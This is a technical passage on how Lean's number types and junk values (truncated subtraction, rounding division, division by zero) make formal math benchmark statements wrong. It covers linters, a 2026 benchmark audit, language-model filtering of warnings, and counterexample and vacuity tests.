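The operators then act on the maximal type, so one integer in the tree can change a subtraction elsewhere. Duchon (2024), in *Coercions from Nat to Int*, evaluated 3 − 4 + 2 with 3 and 4 marked as natural numbers and 2 as an integer. He expected 2, because 3 − 4 is 0 in the natural numbers, but Lean returned 1. The integer 2 had made ℤ the maximal type, so Lean had cast 3 and 4 to integers before subtracting. He got 2 when he wrote the subtraction as `Nat.sub`, which Lean treats as a leaf because it is an ordinary function.

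For natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, the position of the cast determines the result:

| Lean expression | When Lean casts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `(a : ℤ) - (b : ℤ)` | before subtracting | −1 |
| `(a - b : ℤ)` | before subtracting | −1 |
| `((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)` | after subtracting | 0 |

In Ozols's discussion, Ben Eltschig pointed out that a single annotation is enough, so `(a : ℤ) - b` and `a - (b : ℤ)` also give −1. Tao (2023), in *Is there a linarith type tool for Nat subtraction and order*, instead wanted to cast the truncated difference, but Lean kept casting n and m first. Mario Carneiro told him to write `(n - m : ℕ)` to force natural subtraction.

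The types on both sides of an equation or inequality affect how Lean interprets its arithmetic. After Carneiro (2022) reported that Lean rejected `a = b - c` for an integer `a` and natural numbers `b` and `c`, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, changed Lean to cast `b` and `c` to integers before subtracting. If `a` is a natural number, the same equation uses truncated subtraction, so readers need to check the type of `a` to know what the equation means.

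Casting early is usually what a benchmark author wants, but it doesn't reach inside a leaf. Suppose the author first defines `let d := a - b` for natural a and b and later writes `(d : ℤ)`. Lean has already truncated the difference. Sums have the same problem, as Kyle Miller explained in Duchon's discussion: Lean finishes working out each leaf before it computes the maximal type, and a sum is a leaf. This affects expressions such as the following:

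```lean
(∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, (i - 1)) + (0 : ℤ)
(∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, ((i : ℤ) - 1))
```

Here i takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The top expression subtracts in ℕ and gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, although it contains an integer. The bottom expression gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Converting an integer result back to ℕ with `Int.toNat` also truncates, since it returns 0 for every negative integer.

Exponents follow a separate rule. In 2 ^ n + y, with n natural and y real, Lean makes the base 2 real and leaves n natural. This suits another problem in the audit's prompts, which asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The given answer is k = 2 and n = 4, where the difference is −32 and the other side is 32. In the natural numbers the difference is 0, which doesn't divide 32, so the formal version rejects the correct answer. The guard 3 ^ n ≤ 7 ^ k would exclude it too. The exponents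 can stay natural as long as the subtraction takes place in ℤ:

```lean
theorem all_pairs (k n : ℕ) (hk : 0 < k) (hn : 0 < n) :
    (7 : ℤ) ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ (k : ℤ) ^ 4 + (n : ℤ) ^ 2 ↔
      k = 2 ∧ n = 4
```

### Why 1/2 can be 0

Lean takes the type of a numeral such as 2 from the rest of the expression, and uses ℕ if nothing there determines it. Lean's *Natural numbers* gives 10 / 4 = 2 as an example. It also defines f(x) = x − 1 on the integers. There, f (3 - 5) is −3, because f needs an integer and so Lean subtracts in ℤ. Similarly, 1 / 2 has its ordinary value in x = 1 / 2 if x is real, but it is 0 if nothing determines its type, because Lean then divides in ℕ.

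This changes the answer to another problem in the audit's prompts, which asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The correct answer is 5, since n has to exceed 4.5. The Lean version claims that 5 is the least element of this set:

```lean
{n | 1 / 2 < n / 9}
```

Nothing here determines the type of n, so Lean treats it as a natural number. The left side is 0. The right side is also 0 for every n below 9 and becomes 1 at n = 9, so the least element is 9 and the claim about 5 is false.

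Making n an integer doesn't help, because 1 / 2 is 0 in ℤ as well. Making n rational removes the rounding but creates a new error: the set now contains every rational number above 4.5 and has no least element. The hypothesis n ≥ 0 would not restore the original domain, because a nonnegative rational need not be a whole number. The variable has to remain an integer while the division takes place in ℚ:

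```lean
IsLeast {n : ℤ | (1 / 2 : ℚ) < n / 9} 5
```

The annotation on 1 / 2 makes ℚ the maximal type for the whole inequality, so Lean casts n before dividing by 9.

Fractional exponents need their own type annotation because Lean determines the exponent's type separately from the base's. For a real number x, an author might write `x ^ (1 / 2)` to mean the square root. Lean treats the exponent as a natural number, so `1 / 2` is 0 and the power is 1 for every x. Writing `x ^ (1 / 2 : ℝ)` makes the exponent the real number one half.

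### How integer division rounds

If a problem calls for whole-number division, the author needs to know how Lean rounds negative quotients. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Integers* chapter, `x / y` is Euclidean division, which chooses the quotient so that the remainder is at least 0 and less than |y|. This rounds the exact quotient down if y is positive and up if y is negative. Two separate functions round differently. `Int.tdiv` rounds toward zero, and `Int.fdiv` always rounds down. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe integer division as rounding toward zero, which may be because `/` did so in early versions of Lean.

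| x | y | Exact quotient | `x / y` | `Int.tdiv x y` | `Int.fdiv x y` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −7 | 2 | −3.5 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| 7 | −2 | −3.5 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| −7 | −2 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The remainder x % y is 1 in all four rows. Whether a theorem is true can depend on the division convention. For example, (−n) / 2 = −(n / 2) would hold for every integer n if Lean rounded toward zero, but it fails at n = 7, where the left side is −4 and the right side is −3.

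Division by 0 gives 0 under all these conventions, as it does in ℚ and ℝ, so changing the number type doesn't remove the need to guard against a zero divisor.

### Rewriting the formula

An author can often avoid the choice of type by removing the subtraction or division.

| Ordinary formula | Rewritten formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| a = b − c | a + c = b | none |
| a < b − c | a + c < b | none |
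| a = b / c | a · c = b | c ≠ 0 |
| a / b < c / d | a · d < c · b | b and d positive |

In the natural numbers, rewriting a = b - c as a + c = b and a = b / c as a · c = b gives the ordinary meaning even where Lean's subtraction and division do not. The equation 0 = 2 - 3 is true in ℕ because subtraction stops at zero, but 0 + 3 = 2 is false. Likewise, 2 = 5 / 2 is true because division rounds down, but 2 · 2 = 5 is false. The division rewrite still needs the condition c ≠ 0, because a · 0 = 0 holds for every a.

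The inequality 1/2 < n/9 becomes 9 < 2n, and its least solution is 5 in both ℕ and ℤ. The problem about P becomes a theorem with an equation as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem day_160' (t P : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 ≤ t) (h₂ : t ≤ 6)
    (hP : P + 12 * t = t ^ 2 + 180) : P = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

Even reordering the operations would avoid truncation here. In `t ^ 2 + 180 - 12 * t`, `t ^ 2 + 180` is always larger than `12 * t`, so the subtraction never truncates. But this depends on the number 180, and a later edit to the problem could bring truncation back without any warning from Lean.

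Rewriting makes more work for reviewers, who have to check that the new formula is equivalent to the one in the informal statement. As with a guard, the prover can assume c ≤ b if a + c = b is a hypothesis but has to prove it if the equation is the conclusion.

Sums that involve both k and n − k can also be written without subtraction. In Tao's discussion, Heather Macbeth suggested summing over Mathlib's "antidiagonal", the set of pairs of natural numbers that add up to n. Tao found this more elegant in principle, but he would have had to translate much of his planned proof into a form less familiar to most readers.

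### When to stay in the natural numbers

Tao had good reason to keep natural subtraction, because he wanted to replace k by n − k among the exponents 0, …, n of a polynomial, and those exponents have to be natural numbers. Since k never exceeds n, the subtraction never truncates. One of the correct statements in the audit's prompts likewise takes a product over i from 1 to n − 1 and avoids truncation by assuming 0 < n. Natural division is also convenient for rounding down. For example, the largest number of pairs that n people can form is n / 2, which would require a floor function over ℚ.

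A type that is too large can make a condition trivial. In ℚ, every nonzero number divides every other. For example, 3 divides 7 because 7 = 3 · (7/3). If both sides of the divisibility condition in the problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ had been cast to ℚ instead of ℤ, every pair of positive integers would have satisfied it. Mathlib's general definition of a prime counts −3 as a prime integer, so an author who moves a prime p from ℕ to ℤ has to add the hypothesis 0 < p.

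Lean also can't decide by computation whether two real numbers are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a hazard of casting from ℕ to ℝ, and their search for counterexamples relies partly on such computation. For problems that need only fractions, ℚ keeps ordinary division and lets Lean evaluate both sides of an equation. Tactics such as `norm_num` can still prove many numerical facts about real numbers.

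Casts also add steps to proofs. Tao proved a lemma stating that the truncated difference of n and m, cast to ℤ, equals the difference of their casts if m ≤ n and 0 otherwise. He called the proof "surprisingly fiddly", although Carneiro soon found a much shorter one. The tactic `zify` translates statements about natural numbers into statements about integers, but it needs a proof of m ≤ n to move a cast inside n - m. Since Tao's work in 2023, Lean 4 has gained `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic over ℕ and ℤ, so truncated subtraction is now less of an obstacle in linear problems.

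These tactics help with a proof only after somebody has fixed the statement. *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that Lean's conversion tactics cannot repair a statement that is already wrong.

### Truncation in error classifications and training

The FormalRx system diagnoses errors in autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. One of its 28 error types, "truncation error", covers subtraction on natural numbers that stops at 0, division that rounds, and functions on whole numbers that return different values from their continuous counterparts. Wang and colleagues group it with operator-precedence mistakes as an "implementation error", meaning that the formula looks right on paper but Lean computes something else.

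A wrong number type can also cause an error without truncation, and FormalRx has separate categories for this. Bézout's theorem says that the greatest common divisor of a and b equals ax + by for some integers x and y. If x and y have to be natural numbers, the theorem is false, although its formula contains no subtraction. FormalRx calls this an "object type error" because ℕ lacks the negative numbers that the theorem needs. If the type only changes the range of a variable, the category is "domain constraint error". The two categories are hard to tell apart. In a manual check of 200 examples, 196 had the correct label, and FormalRx describes confusion between these categories as typical of the four errors.

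The audit's review prompts are less consistent about truncation. They define a domain mismatch to include truncating subtraction and division, and they classify the problem about P as one. But they classify the n/9 problem, whose error is also truncating division, as a definition mismatch. Each prompt covers one category and requires the model to answer "no" if the error belongs to another, so a model could answer "no" to the same defect in both categories.

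Training a system only on whether Lean accepts its output doesn't teach it to choose ℤ over ℕ, because Lean accepts either type. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) train an autoformalization system with a reward that also depends on whether the formal theorem has the right meaning. A complete proof that Lean accepts earns 0.90 to 1 if the theorem passes the meaning check, but 0.30 if it fails. A system that chose the wrong number type would therefore lose most of the reward, if the check detected the error.

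## Linters that flag unguarded division, subtraction and partial functions

A linter is a program that inspects code and warns about suspicious patterns. In a Lean statement, it can find every operation that can return a junk value and check that each one is guarded, a job the previous sections left to the author. The linter needs neither the informal statement nor a proof of the theorem, so one run can cover thousands of problems.

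Mathlib contributors discussed such a linter in June 2024, after a beginner's question. In *why doesn't this fail?*, rzeta0 (2024) had proved that for natural numbers a and b, if b = a / 3 and a = 4, then b = 4 / 3, and asked why Lean accepted the theorem even though 4/3 is not a natural number. In ℕ, 4 / 3 is 1, so the theorem is true. Yaël Dillies replied that the problem would appear when someone tried to conclude 3 · b = 4, and rzeta0 asked what would happen if nobody tried.

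Damiano Testa, of the University of Warwick, recalled being surprised that Lean accepted 1 - 2 in ℕ without a warning. He suggested a "beginner's linter" that would underline natural subtraction, natural division and a few similar operations, and explain the convention behind each. He also gave 0 - 1 = 1 / 2 as an equation that combines two of these conventions. Lean proves it by evaluating both sides to 0.

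Other participants preferred to change the notation. Eric Wieser pointed to Python, which writes `//` for division that rounds, and Kevin Buzzard also wanted separate symbols for the operations that mathematicians would not recognize. One participant showed that a single line switches off the minus sign for natural numbers:

```lean
attribute [-instance] instSubNat
```

After this line Lean rejects 3 - 5 in ℕ, but it also rejects 5 - 3, because the two expressions have the same types. Riccardo Brasca objected that mathematicians expect 5 - 3 to be a natural number, and that subtractions a - b with b ≤ a are common in Mathlib. He added that for complicated expressions it is impossible in general to tell which side is larger. A ban is therefore impractical for a library, but it is much easier to adopt in a benchmark file, where the author can move the few subtractions to ℤ.

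### Papercut and the garbage-value proposal

A week later the same beginner started another discussion, *not understanding deliberate error with `ring` over ℕ* (rzeta0, 2024), where Dillies proposed a linter named `linter.garbageValue`. It would warn about a total function only if the context contained no hypothesis that its input was good. Dillies's pairs of examples, with and without the hypotheses, amount to the following rules.

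| Expression | Hypotheses that prevent the warning |
|---|---|
| a - b in ℕ | b ≤ a |
| a / b in ℕ or ℤ | b ≠ 0, and b divides a |
| a / b in ℚ | b ≠ 0 |
| sSup s, for a set s of real numbers | s is nonempty and has an upper bound |
| sSup s, for a set s of nonnegative reals with ∞ added | none needed |

The rule for whole-number division is stricter than the guard b ≠ 0, because it also excludes rounding. The last row needs no hypothesis because every set in that number system has a supremum.

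Testa replied that he already had a linter, called papercut, on a development branch, though it didn't cover everything on Dillies's list. For subtraction in ℕ, it printed "Subtraction in ℕ is actually truncated subtraction: e.g. `1 - 2 = 0`!", and it printed similar messages about division rounding in ℕ and ℤ. For the rational numbers, Testa's example was division by a literal 0. The linter ignored context, so a theorem would get the same warning about a - b whether or not b ≤ a was among its hypotheses. Testa thought the linter could take such hypotheses into account but that this would be tricky.

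He submitted papercut to Mathlib as pull request 13999. Seven months later, *An introduction to linters* (Testa, 2025), a talk at the Lean Together conference, still listed it among linters that were in progress or prototypes. By then, Mathlib and its dependencies had 46 linters in use.

As the talk also explains, a syntax linter runs after every command, so its warning appears while the author is still working on the statement. But the text `a - b` is the same for natural numbers and integers, so a linter that warns only about ℕ also needs the type information that Lean records as it processes the command. Testa observed that people who teach a course, prove new results or prepare a contribution to Mathlib expect different things from a linter. A warning at every natural subtraction helps a student who has never heard of truncation, but it would annoy experienced users whose subtractions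 are nearly all safe. Such users learn to ignore warnings or turn them off.

### How atp-checkers searches for a guard

Ammanmanchi and Bhat, in *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, had argued from examples that several popular benchmarks contain serious defects. For the larger audit of 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote atp-checkers, a static analysis tool that comes close to what Dillies had proposed. It tries to prove each guard, so it can recognize a guard that follows from the hypotheses without being one of them. The tool handles a statement in five steps:

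1. Lean elaborates the statement, which means that it works out every type and inserts every cast. The tool can then tell subtraction in ℕ from subtraction in ℤ.
2. The tool walks through the expression tree and picks out the operations on its list.
3. For each one it builds the guard as a goal, such as b ≠ 0 for a / b, or b ≤ a for a - b in ℕ.
4. It tries to prove the goal from the hypotheses available at that point, using three tactics. `assumption` succeeds if the guard is itself a hypothesis, `simp` applies simplification lemmas, and `omega` does linear arithmetic over ℕ and ℤ.
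5. If all three fail, it reports the expression, its location and a suggested fix.

Suppose a theorem about natural numbers contains m / n and has the hypothesis 0 < n. The tool gives no warning, because `omega` derives the guard n ≠ 0 from that hypothesis. In the last section's problem about the quantity t² − 12t + 180 on days 1 to 6, the guard is 12t ≤ t². It is false on all six days, so no tactic can prove it, and the tool reports the subtraction.

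The paper describes twelve checkers, including six for arithmetic that cover natural subtraction, division by zero, remainders, integer division, conversion from ℤ to ℕ, and an "analytic domain" group of inverses, square roots and logarithms. The integer-division checker inspects the numerals, as in 1 / 4, and has no guard to prove. Its reports are only informational because an author may want the rounding. None of the twelve covers suprema, derivatives, integrals or infinite series, although Dillies's examples included the supremum.

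*ATP Checkers*, the README of Shashi456's tool repository, describes two refinements. The tool also tries to prove that the dangerous condition holds, and it attaches a confidence level to each finding. The README lists the broader tactic `grind` in place of `simp`. For example, given the hypothesis n < 3, `omega` can prove that n - 3 truncates. This shows that the expression reaches a junk value, but the statement may still be sound. "If n < 3, then n - 3 = 0" is a true and reasonable fact about truncated subtraction.

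The other refinement concerns guards joined to a claim with "and". In `x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = x`, the tool accepts the left half as a guard for the division on the right. Guards under "there exists" should take this form, and if the tool applies the rule inside a quantifier, it will accept `∃ x, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = x` without a warning. But it doesn't count the same condition as a guard when the whole conjunction is negated or is on the left of an implication. This is more cautious than is logically necessary. At x = 0 the conjunction is false whatever value Lean gives to 1 / 0, so its negation is true and a warning about `¬ (x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = x)` would be a false alarm.

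A statement can be unsafe even when the tool proves its guard. A search that treats everything before an arrow as a hypothesis also accepts a guard misplaced under "there exists", as in `∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 → 2 / x = 3 / x`. Contradictory hypotheses are a similar problem because they imply any guard. For example, adding 12t ≤ t² to the problem about t² − 12t + 180 would remove the warning but leave the statement vacuous. The next section covers the tool's separate check for contradictory hypotheses.

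The following table applies the arithmetic checkers' rules to statements from earlier sections.

| Statement | Guard to prove | Result | Defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive real x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 | x − 1 ≠ 0 | warning | yes |
| t² − 12t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2, for natural t from 1 to 6 | 12t ≤ t² | warning | yes |
| The same, with 12t ≤ t² as a hypothesis | 12t ≤ t² | no warning | yes, vacuous |
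| (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c for all real a, b and c | c ≠ 0 | warning | no |
| The nested supremum of all real x < −3 equals −3 | none | no warning | yes |
| If the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ for every natural n, then n divides a_n | none | no warning | yes, vacuous |

The warnings in the table are certain to appear because each of those guards is false for some permitted input, and Lean cannot prove such a guard from consistent hypotheses. The tool therefore rarely misses an absent guard for the operations on its list, but it cannot determine whether the absence matters.

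### Findings in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which they describe as proven. These 398, called certified findings here, each come with a machine-checkable demonstration, such as a counterexample or a derivation of False from the hypotheses. The other 4,435 (92%) are warnings that somebody still has to judge.

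The table lists one version of each benchmark and the total for all 13. For miniF2F, it uses the current version of Kaiyu Yang's translation into Lean 4.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified | Division by zero | Natural subtraction | Integer division | Analytic domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 1,127 | 582 | 423 | 351 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 81 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
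| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| miniF2F | 488 | 135 | 6 | 34 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 1,518 | 796 | 538 | 540 |

The four arithmetic categories account for 3,392 findings, about 70% of the total. Much of the rest comes from checks that have little to do with junk values, such as one for variables that a statement introduces but never uses.

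The totals count some problems several times. Two versions of miniF2F contain the same corrected statements and differ only in how they split those statements into training and test sets, so each of their 74 findings counts twice. FormalMath also appears twice, once in full and once as a selection of 425 problems. The five versions in the table together have 6,844 problems, 3,915 findings and 361 certified findings.

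Half of the certified findings are axioms and have nothing to do with junk values. All 199 of them are in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. The paper's example is the axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true, since the left side equals −1 + 1/(1 + a), but a benchmark problem should ask for a proof of such a fact rather than supply it as an axiom.

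Without the axioms, the five versions in the table have 162 certified findings, or about one for every 42 problems. Across all 13 versions, 199 remain, and 79 of these are counterexamples. The published breakdown has no column for the other 120, but the only other type of certified issue the paper names is vacuous theorems. These statements are certainly defective, though the cause can be an ordinary translation error rather than a junk value. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe nearly 400 cases as "genuinely broken", but that count includes the axioms and the repeated versions.

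The number of warnings is also a poor measure of a benchmark's quality. The audit covered two versions of Yang's miniF2F translation, one from November 2023 and one with later corrections to the statements. Certified findings fell from 13 to 6 and counterexamples from 5 to none, but total findings rose from 79 to 135, and division warnings alone rose from 14 to 34. Comparing the versions by their warnings would therefore favor the earlier, worse version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against reading the counts as error rates.

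### Warnings about sound statements

The discussion in which Dillies made the garbage-value proposal had begun with a statement that any guard-based linter would flag. The beginner had proved (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² for integers and then changed the type to ℕ on purpose, hoping for an error:

```lean
example {a b : ℕ} : (a - b) * (a + b) = a ^ 2 - b ^ 2
```

The tactic `ring`, which proves identities by expanding both sides, failed with a message showing a partly expanded equation, which the beginner found hard to interpret. Julian Berman explained that the message meant only that `ring` had not finished the proof, so it was not evidence that the identity was false. Philippe Duchon then pointed out that the identity is true in ℕ.

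If b ≤ a, neither subtraction truncates and the usual algebra applies. If a < b, then a - b is 0, so the left side is 0. The right side is also 0, because a² < b². Kyle Miller posted a Lean proof along these lines. Wieser found that Mathlib already had the identity as a lemma, and he generalized it to other number systems with truncated subtraction.

A guard-based linter still reports both subtractions, because the statement implies neither b ≤ a nor b² ≤ a². Adding b ≤ a as a hypothesis would be a poor response to the warning. Miller considered it an advantage that the lemma doesn't need that hypothesis. Even with it, `omega` could not derive b² ≤ a², because that step is not linear.

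In other false alarms the guard is present but the tactics don't find it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that the tactics prove about 60% of valid guards, which leaves roughly four in ten properly guarded operations with a warning. They give several causes. An author may define a type of positive real numbers,

```lean
def PosReal := {x : ℝ // 0 < x}
```

and divide by one of its members. The guard is then part of the type, while the checker works only with the underlying real number. The condition 0 < x can also be a field of a structure, a bundle of data and assumptions that the theorem mentions only by name. In other cases the guard follows only after Lean unfolds several definitions.

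`omega` also can't prove inequalities over the reals, because it works only over ℕ and ℤ. For example, the division in the axiom about −a/(1 + a) is safe because a > −1 implies 1 + a > 0, but `omega` can't prove that implication when a is real.

### Filtering the warnings with language models

Ammanamanchi and colleagues passed the warnings to language models to reduce the false alarms. For each type of warning, a prompt explains Lean's convention and lists facts that can supply a guard, such as that a prime is at least 2 or that x² + c is nonzero if c is positive. The model also receives the theorem and the warning, but no informal statement. It returns a verdict with a one-sentence reason.

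The prompt for remainders wrongly states that "p is odd" does not imply p ≠ 0, although 0 is even. A model that follows this instruction will keep a warning about n % p that it should discard.

The filter is meant to find guards that the tactics missed. In the human labels used to evaluate it, a warning is correct if no guard exists and a false positive if one does. The prompt for natural subtraction likewise has the model decide whether b ≤ a is provable. By this standard, the warnings about (a - b) * (a + b) = a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 are correct and should stay, even though the statement has no defect. The filter's precision is therefore the share of remaining warnings where no guard exists, which is higher than the share that point to a defective statement.

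The labeled set consists of 55 warnings from ProverBench. According to the paper, 42 of them lack a guard and 13 have a hidden one. A filter that kept every warning would therefore have an accuracy of 76.4%.

| Filter | Accuracy | Recall | False positives kept | Correct warnings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83.3% | 0.86 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 0.83 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.81 | 4 | 6 |
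| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5% | 1.00 | 17 | 0 |
| Keeping every warning | 76.4% | 1.00 | 13 | 0 |

Recall is the share of correct warnings that a filter keeps. On these figures, the three better models beat the trivial filter by only 5 to 7 percentage points and lose 14% to 19% of the correct warnings. DeepSeek-V3 does worse than using no filter.

These figures cannot all describe the same set of warnings. DeepSeek-V3 could not have kept 17 false positives from a set that contained only 13. Its results fit a set of 54 warnings, 37 correct and 17 false, all of which it kept. Gemini's figures fit the same set. Keeping every warning in that set would score 68.5%, so DeepSeek-V3 would only match that score, and Gemini would beat it by about 15 points instead of 7. GPT-5.2's figures fit the stated 42 correct and 13 false warnings, so its advantage over no filter is three warnings out of 55. Claude's accuracy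 fits 54 warnings, but its recall fits neither set. The ranking of the three better models and the size of their advantage over no filter are therefore unreliable.

GPT-5.2 discarded 17 of the 55 warnings, and 7 of those 17 were correct. Its typical mistakes included overlooking guards in subtypes and nested structures, cases the filter was designed to handle. It did about equally well on each type of warning, judging 25 of 30 correctly for division, 12 of 15 for natural subtraction and 8 of 10 for the analytic functions.

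The paper then applies GPT-5.2 to all ProverBench warnings in these three categories:

| Category | Before the filter | After the filter | ProverBench count in the main audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 187 | 142 | 81 |
| Natural subtraction | 89 | 52 | 7 |
| Analytic domain | 151 | 83 | 19 |
| Total | 427 | 277 | 107 |

The filter removed 150 warnings, or 35%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a manual check found every known correct warning still in place. This is hard to reconcile with the labeled set, also drawn from ProverBench, where seven of the 17 warnings the same model discarded were correct. At that rate, about 60 of the 150 warnings removed in the full run would have been correct, although 17 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

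The last column raises another problem, because the main audit has only 107 ProverBench findings in the three categories and 370 of any type. Both numbers should be at least 427 if the two runs used the same checkers on the same problems. The labeled set alone has 15 natural-subtraction warnings, while the main audit has 7. The filter may have run on the output of an earlier version of the checkers, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 35% reduction therefore can't be applied to the audit's 4,833 findings.

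Processing the labeled set cost between $0.09 and $0.42, depending on the model, and the cheapest model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, also had the highest reported accuracy. A benchmark author can therefore afford to run several models and use their verdicts to decide which warnings to read first. Deleting the warnings that a model rejects is riskier, because reviewers will never see the correct warnings that it wrongly rejected.

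## Trying to disprove the statement and testing its degenerate cases

A linter's warning leaves open whether a missing guard does any harm. A counterexample settles that question for one kind of defect, because it proves that the formal statement is false. Most benchmark theorems have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H(x) stands for all the hypotheses and C(x) for the conclusion. Two tests apply to such a theorem. The negation test looks for an x that satisfies H(x) but not C(x). The vacuity test tries to derive False from H(x) alone. Each amounts to a new theorem that a person or a prover can try to prove:

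```lean
theorem original (x : ℝ) (h : H x) : C x
theorem negation : ¬ ∀ (x : ℝ) (h : H x), C x
theorem vacuity (x : ℝ) (h : H x) : False
```

| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of `negation` | The original is false, so every prover will fail on it |
| Lean accepts a proof of `vacuity` | The original is vacuous, and so is any theorem with the same hypotheses |
| Lean accepts a proof of `original` | The original is true, though it may be vacuous or unfaithful |
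| Nobody finds any of these proofs | Very little |

An author needs both tests because the negation test cannot expose a vacuous statement. No x satisfies such a statement's hypotheses, so it has no counterexample. The last row is uninformative because a search can fail when the statement is true, when the counterexample lies outside the range searched, or when the prover is too weak to verify it.

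A disproof must also negate the whole statement, including its parameters and hypotheses. Negating only the conclusion gives a theorem with hypothesis H(x) and conclusion ¬C(x). This means that C fails for every x satisfying H, although one failure is enough to disprove the original statement. The theorem is also provable when no x satisfies H, so a vacuously true statement would seem to have a disproof. The system prompt of *h1* (2026), a prover that may submit a disproof in place of a proof, therefore includes an instruction to move every parameter and hypothesis inside the negation.

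### Tracing a counterexample to its source

FormalMath problem 5164 is the earlier example about the numbers a² + 1 and b² − 4b + 5. Its Lean version claims that the first set is strictly contained in the second, where a and b are positive natural numbers. The negation test needs a member of the first set that is missing from the second. Taking a = 1 gives 1² + 1 = 2. On the other side, truncation keeps every value at 5 or more:

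```lean
example (b : ℕ) : b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5 ≠ 2 := by omega
```

The number 2 is therefore in the first set but not the second, and the claimed inclusion is false.

The next step is to try the same counterexample on the informal statement. In ordinary arithmetic, b = 1 gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, so 2 belongs to both sets and the counterexample fails. The error is therefore in the translation, and changing the number type fixes it.

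Sometimes the counterexample also refutes the informal statement, so a more careful translation cannot repair the problem. Rute (2025) gave an example in *ProverBench*, a discussion of that benchmark on the Lean community's forum. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n whose value at each i from 0 to n is i modulo 2. According to the problem, P(n + 1) is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. For n = 1, P(x) must be x, so P(2) is 2, not 0.

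### Small ranges and random values

For statements about whole numbers, the cheapest search evaluates the claim over a small range. The earlier problem about t² − 12t + 180 on days 1 to 6 takes one line:

```lean
#eval (List.range 7).filter fun t =>
  decide (1 ≤ t ∧ ¬ (t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2))
```

Lean prints `[2]`, the only day on which the claimed equivalence fails. `#eval` runs a program but doesn't prove the result, so the author still has to turn it into a Lean proof, which is easy here because both sides are concrete numbers.

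Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a counterexample checker that automates this. It tries small finite domains, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists, and evaluates the result with the tactics `decide` and `native_decide`. It found 55 counterexamples in FormalMath, about one for every 100 problems. It found 5 in ProofNet and 1 in a corrected version of that benchmark. A counterexample that depends on `native_decide` is slightly weaker evidence, because that tactic relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

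Testing a small range of inputs works well for finding junk values, because many operations produce them at 0, 1 or another small number. It works less well for finding ordinary mathematical errors. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n first fails at n = 40, where the value is 41².

Random testing covers a wider range. Mathlib's tactic for it was called `slim_check` in 2024 and is now `plausible`. In the discussion that rzeta0 started about (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², Damiano Testa ran it on two equations over the natural numbers. It rejected a − b = a + b, which fails, for example, when a = 0 and b = 1. It reported success on the difference of squares, which means only that the equation held for every sample it tried. That identity is true in ℕ, so no sample could have refuted it.

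Random testing is weak when the hypotheses are hard to satisfy. A random triple of numbers will rarely solve a given equation, and a sample that violates a hypothesis cannot disprove the theorem. Lean cannot compare real numbers by computation, but an author can search over ℚ instead if the statement uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Division by 0 gives 0 in both ℚ and ℝ, so a rational counterexample to a "for every" claim about such formulas is also a counterexample over ℝ.

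Other proof assistants have had such tools for longer. Isabelle's Quickcheck tests a statement on random values, and its Nitpick translates the statement so that a solver can look for a small finite counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues drew on both for their checkers, but note that the techniques are harder to transfer to Lean because of its richer type system. They mention Chako, which connects Lean to a similar model finder, as recent progress.

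### Degenerate inputs

Instead of sampling blindly, an author can substitute the inputs that people tend to forget.

| Input to try | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 for a whole number | Did the informal problem mean only positive numbers, or only primes? |
| A value that makes a denominator 0 | Does the claim change at that value? |
| The empty set | Does the supremum, infimum or minimum still mean anything? |
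| A constant function | Did the informal problem mean distinct objects? |

A constant function refutes an early CombiBench translation of a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. The original problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version described the points as a function from 997 indices to the plane. A constant function, which sends every index to the same point, satisfies every hypothesis but produces only one red point. The benchmark's maintainers later required the function to be injective, so that different indices give different points.

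In another early CombiBench translation, substituting 0 exposed contradictory hypotheses. The problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word made of the letters a and b. Its smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive n. The Lean version expressed this with two hypotheses:

```lean
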